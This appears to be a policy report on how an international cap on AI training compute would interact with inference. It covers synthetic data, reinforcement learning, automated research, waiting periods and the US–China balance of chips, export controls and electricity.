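Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models are larger and reason for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task is rising because models now take on longer tasks. It finds that a model costs about 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length that the model completes half the time, and that this share hasn't grown as models have improved. A cap on training would limit the size of new models more than the length of their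 reasoning.

### Cheap models and expensive ones

The choice of model can affect the cost of a task more than a year of falling prices does. Choyleva's *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* reports that Artificial Analysis's benchmarks cost an average of $0.03 per test to run on DeepSeek V4-Flash and $3.16 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found an even wider gap among agents that work with data, where GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task and the Chinese model GLM cost at most $0.055.

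These ratios of more than 100 to 1 don't measure how much more useful work a fleet can do by running the cheap model. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Claude Fable 5 differ in capability, so V4-Flash will fail at some tasks that Fable 5 completes, however much is spent on it. List prices also include profit, which varies between companies, so the ratio of compute could be smaller or larger than the ratio of prices. A cheap model may also need more attempts. The Signal, a newsletter, describes a study of 246 tasks by the research company AlphaSense in which expensive American models finished complex work for less money in total than cheap Chinese ones, because they used fewer tokens and steps.

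For simple work in large volumes, such as sorting invoices, a model that needs less compute may be good enough. A country could then do the same work with a much smaller fleet of chips than it would need if it ran its best model for everything.

### What cheaper inference does to a lead

Suppose one country has ten times as many chips as its rival, both run the same models, and the larger fleet is just big enough to do all the work that either economy has for AI. If efficiency triples every year and demand stays the same, the smaller fleet can also do all that work after about two years (3² = 9). The confidence interval above gives a range of one to five years. From then on, the larger country would have no use for its extra chips.

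If demand grows as fast as efficiency, the smaller fleet never catches up. Both fleets do three times as much AI work each year as the year before, so the larger still does ten times as much as the smaller. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described this kind of growth in Britain, where more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal.

Recent spending fits the Jevons paradox better than fixed demand. The price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, but spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to an index cited by Fortune (2026). Buyers must have been using many more tokens. But some of that growth probably came from better models and new kinds of agents, and a training cap would slow the arrival of both.

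There are also signs that demand has limits. In September, Fortune reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that the companies that spend most on AI cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. The share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month. A single month is weak evidence, and a company that switches to a cheaper model can spend less while using more tokens. But the figures suggest that many customers already have work for which the best model isn't worth its price.

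### Where more copies stop helping

Even when there is plenty to do, extra agents help less once something else, often human review, limits the work. If ten million agents each produced an hourly report that took a person six minutes to check, a million people would need to be checking reports at any given time. Adding ten million more agents without more reviewers would only lengthen the queue. An organisation could skip the checks, but a model fails half the time on tasks of the length used in Redwood Research's comparison.

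Missing information is another limit. Copies of one model have learned the same things and tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them studying the same incomplete sales records will mostly repeat one another. A company may gain more by giving ten agents better records than by adding a thousand more.

Physical work takes time however many agents there are. If a new battery needs 80 days of analysis and 20 days in the laboratory, an unlimited number of agents could at best reduce the 100 days to 20, a fivefold speedup. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed* similarly argues that after a discovery, AI can speed up the work of figuring out how to manufacture the invention in quantity and sell it, but won't automate that work.

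Some steps in research can't begin until others have finished. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* concludes that such limits on working in parallel could delay very rapid progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

Extra copies of an AI are most useful when a country has many separate jobs for them. A million agents can divide up a search of its software for security flaws well, since each can take a different program. Somebody still has to repair the flaws, test the repairs and install them on machines in use.

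## Using models already trained to build better ones

A developer can also use inference compute to build better models. Trained models can generate training data for new ones, produce the practice attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and help with research on algorithms. Developers can also learn from records of how people use the models. If these methods work under a cap, a large inference fleet would both increase the amount of AI work done and keep improving the models, and the cap is meant to slow that improvement.

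### Training on text that models wrote

According to Ord's essay for Forethought, the web holds about 30 times as many tokens as are used to pre-train a model on GPT-4's scale, but too little of that text is of high quality. He cites court documents according to which Meta's Llama 3 team turned to LibGen, a pirate library, because they couldn't reach GPT-4's level without it.

Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes and another trains on, could fill the gap. In mathematics and programming, a developer can keep only the proofs or programs that pass a check. For essays, Ord suggests several rounds of editing, followed by grading for originality and errors. A developer could use the same grading to remove the worst human-written text.

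A cap would count the compute spent on training with synthetic data, but it might not count the compute spent on generating that data. Epoch AI lists synthetic data among the things companies spend compute on before the final training run, so a limit on that run alone would not cover it. A treaty could close this gap by counting inference that forms part of the training process, as the EU's AI Act does on Ord's reading.

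If the treaty left the gap open, a larger fleet would give its developer only a small advantage. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would let a model with 100 billion active parameters train on about 1.7 trillion tokens. One million H100s, writing 500 million tokens per second as in the earlier example, could produce that much in under an hour. Any further text would help only by letting the developer be more selective. In a year, the fleet could write about 9,500 times as much text as the training run could use, while a rival with a tenth of the chips could write 950 times as much. If quality followed a bell curve, the best of 9,500 samples would be about 3.8 standard deviations above average and the best of 950 about 3.2. The developer would gain this advantage only if it could recognise the best samples.

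### How reinforcement learning uses inference

Each round of reinforcement learning begins with inference, because the model has to attempt a task many times before a grader can score the results. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how this works for programming. Developers take a past change to a public program and the tests that came with it, then ask the model to make the same change. An attempt succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the other tests still pass. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to train DeepSeek-V3.2. Harder tasks need more attempts, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries produces few successes to reinforce.

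The share of compute spent generating answers depends on how many of those answers the developer trains on. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six.

- If the developer learns from every token, writing takes 2 of every 8 operations, or 25%.
- If the developer learns from one token in ten, writing takes 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%.

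Developers have reason to discard attempts. For example, when every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Writing attempts also takes a larger share of the chips' time than of their operations. If the chips reach 10% utilisation while the model writes and 40% while it learns, writing takes 57% of the time even if the developer discards nothing.

During a reinforcement learning run, a cluster may run the model for most of that time, just as it would for customers. A treaty that counted only the computation that adjusts parameters could leave most of the run outside the cap. Company accounts don't clearly separate training from other uses either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training,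 research and internal use of Claude, its family of models. Those three uses are combined in a single figure, and the filing describes compute as one resource shared across all workloads.

Reinforcement learning has also become a much larger part of training. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites figures from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's article. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that this share will reach 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%.

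Other evidence supports the direction of the change, but not its size. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI prioritized post-training. Some developers made this shift later. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel put post-training at about 5% of pre-training compute for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. That is slightly below the SemiAnalysis figures for OpenAI and Anthropic two years earlier. Google had spent a similarly small share on post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

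### Ord's second argument

Ord argues that extra inference can make up for less training, and that developers can also use the improved answers to train a better model of the same size. The developer amplifies a model by letting it reason at length or search through many possibilities, then trains a new model to give the amplified model's answers directly, a step called distillation. The new model is better than the original when neither uses extra inference, and the developer can then amplify it too.

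DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. Given a position, its neural network estimated which moves a strong player would choose and who would win. A search program ran the network thousands of times to explore moves and replies, and the two together played much better than the network alone. DeepMind had this combined system play itself in batches of 25,000 games, then trained the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the results of the games.

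After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to 0. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games. With search, it was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network was rated 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional.

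Playing 29 million games in batches of 25,000 takes about 1,160 rounds. A language model might also improve through many small rounds, each well below a cap on individual training runs. To prevent this, a treaty would have to apply the cap to the total compute used to train a model and its predecessors.

Ord says it isn't at all clear that the method would work for language models. Progress might level off quickly, each new model might need many more parameters, or the engineering might take years. Go also suits the method better than most work does, because the rules determine who won.

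The evidence that laboratories already do this is circumstantial. Ruiloba Portilla found that developers were making models smaller, and training them on more text, than the standard sizing rule recommends. Relative to the recommended size, models halved roughly every 15 months. Smaller models make synthetic data cheaper to produce, and he argues that the preconditions for Ord's loop are in place, though he can't tell from his data whether anyone is running it. But a company with millions of customers would want small models anyway because they are cheap to run, so the trend is weak evidence that laboratories are using them to train better ones.

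Kourabi and Patel offer more direct evidence, reporting that laboratories save the records of earlier reinforcement learning attempts and feed them into later stages of training. Models therefore already learn from their predecessors' work. That is one part of Ord's loop, but it doesn't show that repeated rounds keep producing gains. Model size may also set a limit. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found that a model below a critical size can't learn rare and complex tasks however much data it gets.

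### AI research by AI

Models can also help discover better algorithms. Outlook Business reports in *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* that Anthropic's models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research.

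Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published these figures, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, dismissed the post containing them as rhetoric for that sale. The figures also measure the amount of code, which is a poor measure of how good the ideas behind it are. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help is more relevant, and that speedup is far less than eightfold.

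One likely reason for the difference is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Automated researchers would need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. In the same post, two of Anthropic's leaders argued that chips, power and network bandwidth limit progress more than intelligence does.

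A cap on training FLOP wouldn't count the inference that automated researchers use. It would cover any experiment that trains a model, but each experiment would probably count as a separate run. One million H100s could do about 1.3 million runs of 10²² FLOP in a year, and even the MIRI draft requires no approval below that size. Experiments of this size might be a better guide to the largest runs under a cap than they are today, because they would be only a hundred times smaller than the largest run the draft allows. This is presumably why the draft also bans the research itself.

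### Learning from users

Deployment gives a developer records of what people ask for, which answers they accept and where an agent fails. According to Kourabi and Patel, well-chosen user data let Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, train their own competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), by the investment research firm Morningstar, describes a cycle in which usage improves the models and better models attract more usage. Morningstar regards this cycle as an early form of an advantage that could help AI companies stay profitable.

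A training cap would count only the later training on the records, which may be brief, and not the compute used to serve those customers. The benefit depends on how much the chips are used as well as how many there are, since idle chips produce no records. It also depends on who runs the model. When a foreign company downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it on its own chips, that company keeps the records.

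A large population doesn't guarantee useful data. Qian points out that Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers and that Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other. She adds that raw data is hard to turn into the specialised material that post-training needs, and that China's industry for producing it is at a very early stage. In the United States, Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its office software, but Kourabi and Patel say internal politics has kept it from training on that behaviour.

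### Who gains from better algorithms

Under a cap, better algorithms could let every country produce a better model each year from a training run of the same size. The country with the most chips could run more automated researchers and experiments, so its algorithms might improve faster. Whether its lead kept growing would depend on how quickly its discoveries spread to other countries.

Suppose better algorithms multiply the value of a capped run by five each year in the country with the larger fleet and by three in the other. If neither country learns of the other's discoveries, the larger country's run is worth 4.6 times its rival's after three years ((5 ÷ 3)³), and the gap keeps growing. If the rival can copy each discovery after six months, the gap stops growing at about 2.2 times (the square root of five). These rates are invented, but at any steady rate a fixed delay in copying limits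 the lead, however many researchers the larger fleet runs.

Copying a result is also cheaper than discovering it. Epoch AI notes that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Published papers, open-weight models and employees who change jobs all make this easier.

A company can distill a rival's model by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers, even if the rival publishes nothing about how the model works. Morningstar attributes the impressive performance of Chinese open-weight models partly to efficient algorithms and partly to large-scale distillation of American models. A training cap would count the distilling company's training run but not the inference and experiments that produced the original model.

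Distillation, however, requires access to the original model, and Qian reports that American policy circles are pressing for stronger measures against distillation. A laboratory could also keep its best model for internal research. Ord warns that companies might then advance a long way without outsiders knowing, because he reads the EU's rules as requiring oversight only once a model is deployed. A country with a large fleet of chips would therefore gain most from automated research if its laboratories kept both their methods and their models secret.

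### Limiting post-training or making new models wait

MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would restrict reinforcement learning and distillation, but how tightly depends on which compute the treaty counts. A model with 100 billion active parameters could train on about 170 billion tokens if the treaty counted only the compute used for training on them. If it also counted the compute used to generate the tokens, and the developer discarded nine in ten, the model could train on only 38 billion. In this case, leaving out generation would allow a run that used more than four times the nominal limit.

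The treaty would also have to define where post-training begins. Laboratories now insert a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training. Kourabi and Patel say this is one place where records from reinforcement learning go. A developer could move work into that stage to escape the tighter limit on post-training. Even the tightest limit on post-training would not stop models from doing research on algorithms.

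Under Amodei's waiting period, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has said it will observe a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

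Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much later each milestone would arrive. The table gives his median estimates. He didn't give separate figures for the pause in pre-training, only a delay to "dangerous capabilities".

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
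|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| One 6-week pause in pre-training, with research continuing | 2 to 3 days (dangerous capabilities) | no separate figure |

If the model is roughly right, controlling what new AI models do inside the laboratory slows progress more than briefly delaying the training of the next one. Lifland says the distributions behind the medians are wide and the figure for the pause is probably slightly too low. He also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. If the wait didn't cover every improvement, a developer might release a series of small upgrades and argue that none was significantly more capable than the last. He thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days is too short on its own and prefers to cap the compute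 that goes into AI research.

A waiting period would also have less effect under a training cap than without one. Models that had already completed the waiting period could keep doing research indefinitely, and a cap would reduce the number of new models that had to wait. Inspectors would need to know what a model was working on as well as how much compute it used.

Amodei proposes the waiting period for American law, so it would bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones. By Lifland's estimate, the two-month delay to automated AI research would use up between a sixth and a third of the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei thinks American laboratories have. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

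## How much AI the United States and China can each run

Running AI for better answers, more work or faster research takes chips, and the United States has several times as many as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI compute has gone since 2022. It estimates that, as of October 2026, 72% was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips made there.

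That is a ratio of about seven to one. It measures where the chips are, but a country's capacity to run models also depends on who rents the chips, how many are used for training, and how well they run inference.

### The two national stocks

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the American advantage higher in May 2025, at roughly ten to one. The American share of new compute has been rising, so the lower figure for 2026 probably reflects a different way of counting. That share was 60% to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. China received about 18% of the chips over the whole period but under 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

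Estimates of China's total compute vary widely, partly because they count different things. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) reports the official figure, equivalent to about 788,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips from every source. As a check, ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need, but acknowledges that this took more guesswork. ServerNews' Russian-language article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports IFP's estimate. The most recent figure is derived from ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026.

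| Estimate of China's compute | Million H100-equivalents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure, June 2025 | 0.8 | Capacity that officials reported |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | about 2 | Chips in China, about a third of them smuggled |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | 2.7 | Imports, smuggled chips, Chinese chips and foreign cloud access |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | 2.8 | Compute that China's workloads need |
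| IFP, 2026 | 4.6 | Imports, smuggled chips, Chinese chips and foreign cloud access |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 | All supply, about a fifth of it rented abroad |

Two of these totals are calculated from shares. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's compute, and ChinaTalk puts rented compute at about 1.2 million H100s, a fifth of the supply. Some of the increase down the table is real growth, since companies everywhere were buying chips quickly. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems in a sector that discloses little.

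World totals give a rough figure for the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the global stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship another 23 million in 2026. The total would be about 40 million, excluding new chips from other makers. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share, the United States would have about 29 million and China about four million. The Chinese figure is close to IFP's, excluding the roughly one million chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

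### What a cap would free for inference

Many of these chips train models or run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, and that OpenAI and four American rivals together used about 6.1 million. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025 and half for research and development, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. About two-thirds of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

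How much compute a training cap would free depends on how much research stopped along with the largest runs. In 2024, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If that share still held in 2025, there would be two extremes:

- A cap that stopped only the final runs would free 5% of OpenAI's compute and enlarge its inference fleet by a tenth.
- A cap that stopped all research and training would free 50% and double the inference fleet.

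The result would probably fall between the two extremes, since developers could continue smaller training runs and experiments. If the other four laboratories divide their compute as OpenAI does, the second extreme would free about three million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's earlier count of China's total compute.

A cap on AI training wouldn't restrict most American AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They rent chips to many customers and run AI in their own products.

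China would probably gain proportionally less. IFP puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to one, according to ServerNews. If that figure is comparable with the seven-to-one ratio for all compute, the United States devotes more than twice as large a share of its chips to training as China does. Suppose, for illustration, that the American share is 40% and that China has one unit of compute for every seven in the United States:

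- The United States uses 2.8 units for training and research and 4.2 for inference.
- China uses 2.8 ÷ 16 = 0.175 units for training and research and 0.825 for inference.
- The American advantage in inference is 4.2 ÷ 0.825, or about five to one.

A cap that moved all of this compute to inference would raise the American advantage from 5:1 to 7:1. The 40% figure is invented, and IFP's ratio may apply only to the largest training clusters, but any cap that freed a larger share of American chips than of Chinese chips would widen the gap in inference.

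American chips also serve much of the world. OpenAI has around a billion users, about three times the US population, so most of them must live elsewhere. The American economy therefore gets less inference than the size of the country's chip fleet suggests, although the US government could give domestic users priority in a crisis.

### Why inference suits Chinese chips better than training

Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Inference is easier because one copy of a model needs far fewer chips and separate copies don't have to communicate. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips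 already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

China can use more of its compute for inference than for frontier training. In ChinaTalk's model, rented chips provide a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models. At least 40% of the total must therefore be unsuitable for such training, because the chips are too weak or the clusters too small, but much of it could still run models for users.

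Huawei designed its latest chips around the difference between reading a prompt, which takes mostly arithmetic, and writing an answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth. The Ascend 950PR, designed for reading, uses a cheaper kind of memory that can move 1.6 terabytes (TB) per second. The 950DT uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and can move 4 TB per second. That is slightly more than an H100 can move, but the 950DT does only about half as much arithmetic.

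China's 950DT also looks like better value when measured by bandwidth rather than arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes it sells for about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar.

Real performance probably favours Nvidia more than these specifications do. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI notes that inference software can change performance on identical hardware more than tenfold. Huawei hopes to compensate by connecting up to 8,192 chips in one system. That could work well for mixture-of-experts models, because each chip would hold fewer experts, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well it works.

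### Too few chips and too little memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia ships 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Nvidia's output of computing power would be about 25 times as large as Huawei's.

The gap looks different in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips of each type Huawei will make allow a rough calculation:

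- The 950PR: 750,000 chips at 1.6 TB per second = 1.2 million TB per second.
- The older 910C: 430,000 chips at 3.2 TB per second = 1.4 million.
- The 950DT: 320,000 chips at 4 TB per second = 1.3 million.
- Total: 3.9 million TB per second, or the bandwidth of about 1.2 million H100s.

By the same measure, Epoch AI's figures imply about 21 million H100s for Nvidia. The gap in new capacity for generating text is therefore about 18-fold, somewhat smaller than the 25-fold gap in arithmetic.

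Huawei can't easily make more chips because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, which was enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Huawei would then depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese producers, chiefly CXMT, which are expanding quickly but started from very little. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers want the same memory.

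With Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, Huawei could make about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise that share to 11%. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China's memory industry expands very fast and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's expected output in 2028 is about seven times that.

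### American chips inside China

A change in American export policy could add to China's capacity much faster than Huawei can. Nvidia's H20, which outperforms an H100 at inference, was the main legal supply until the United States tightened its controls in 2025. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, had criticised officials for taking months to act while chips suited to deployment kept reaching China. After the controls were tightened, Nvidia reported no H20 sales in China for the quarter ending in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed.

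Since January 2026, the United States has considered applications to export the H200, a more powerful chip. ServerNews reports that sellers must show the exports don't disadvantage American buyers, and that the chips must be independently tested in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

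Smugglers also supply some of China's chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the high end of that range, China's stock would be nearly a million H100-equivalents larger than under the central estimate, but still far below the American total.

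### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies also use American chips in other countries, above all in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk finds that three data centres there hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department advised for years that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

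The rule that the department released on 16 November 2026 changes this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. ChinaTalk puts the threshold at about 760 H100s, and it works out to about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. On the earlier assumptions, 760 H100s could run about 7,600 agents, so the rule covers large inference services as well as training.

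The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies already providing more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly.

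How much compute China loses will depend on enforcement. The department will judge applications case by case and has named no criteria. Compute used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt, and the operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The rule doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. WilmerHale notes that the department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law wasn't enough. That support could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

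ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would delay the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The department had already stopped one large expansion by returning applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have roughly doubled the rented supply.

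### Electricity

China has a large advantage in electricity, which it needs because its own chips are less energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia runs 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI's fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. These figures suggest that Huawei's chips need about twice as much electricity for the same compute, though the two power figures may not cover exactly the same equipment.

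Cheap, plentiful power makes that inefficiency tolerable, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. At Horinger's rate, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need less than two gigawatts, while ChinaTalk cites an expected 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States by the end of the year. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also argues that a country's need for energy depends on its supply of chips. The group expects the United States to find enough power through 2028, but it concedes that China would be in a stronger position if AI advanced more slowly and the contest lasted into the 2030s.

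A power shortage could still leave American chips without electricity. But with a seven-to-one American lead, six out of every seven American chips would have to sit idle before the two countries had the same capacity.

### Signs of shortage

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later. It said demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limit of its capacity, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Moonshot AI pauses new signups for Kimi K3*. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that many users also found the model noticeably slower than its American competitors. Storing K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 18 H100s even at four bits per parameter, not counting the memory needed for users' text.

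Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July. Open release helps a Chinese model spread despite China's chip shortage, but the developer gives up some revenue. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues that a lack of advanced hardware makes it harder for Chinese companies to serve customers abroad directly.

Other evidence suggests that the shortage goes beyond one company underestimating demand. *A big lesson of my China visit*, published in Understanding AI after a ten-day trip that included visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that compute shortages were holding back the industry. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry, and Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply roughly the same.

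American companies also need more compute than they have. Anthropic has been looking for more to meet rapidly growing demand, and both Anthropic and Google rent chips from SpaceX, which develops competing models. So an American laboratory that runs short may be able to rent from a rival. Chinese laboratories have a smaller domestic supply, and since November they have also faced restrictions on renting abroad.

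### How large the gap is

The United States can probably run five to seven times as much AI as China. The higher figure compares chips inside each country. The lower one divides the rough American total of 29 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's implied six million for China, which includes chips rented abroad. The ratio of projected spending is similar, at about 7.5 to one, although the same money doesn't buy the same compute in both countries. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), Goldman Sachs projected that five large American companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones about $102 billion.

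Counting H100-equivalents may understate the American advantage in running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips account for much of the difference, the United States gained the most, because it receives most of those chips.

The greatest uncertainty is how much compute Chinese companies rent, because cloud companies don't publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. Sellers had by then delivered about 20 million worldwide since 2022. At the upper bound, China would have had access to about as much compute as the United States. That is very unlikely, because cloud companies have many other customers and the known Chinese sites abroad are far smaller. It is therefore fairly certain that the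 United States has access to several times as much compute as China, though the exact multiple is uncertain.

The gap is more likely to widen than to narrow. IFP expected China's compute to nearly double in 2027, but that forecast relied on rented compute growing from one million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, growth that the November rule is meant to prevent. The amount of new AI compute sold worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, and most of it goes to the United States. A treaty that also capped chip production, as two of the drafts would, might instead keep the ratio near its current level.

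## Why wide use of a technology can matter more than inventing it

A country can own several times as many chips as its rival and still gain less from them if its firms, hospitals and agencies can't use the output. The third premise of the argument, that wide use turns AI into national strength, rests largely on research into how earlier technologies spread.

### Four meanings of "using AI"

People who say that a country "uses AI" may mean any of four things, and a hospital can reach one without reaching the next.

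| | Meaning | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People could use a model if they wanted to | The hospital owns a server with a model installed |
| Adoption | Somebody uses it at all | A few doctors ask it questions |
| Intensity | How often people use it, and for how much of their work | Most doctors use it every day |
| Reorganisation | People change how they work to make the most of it | The model drafts every discharge summary, and the staff who wrote them do other work |

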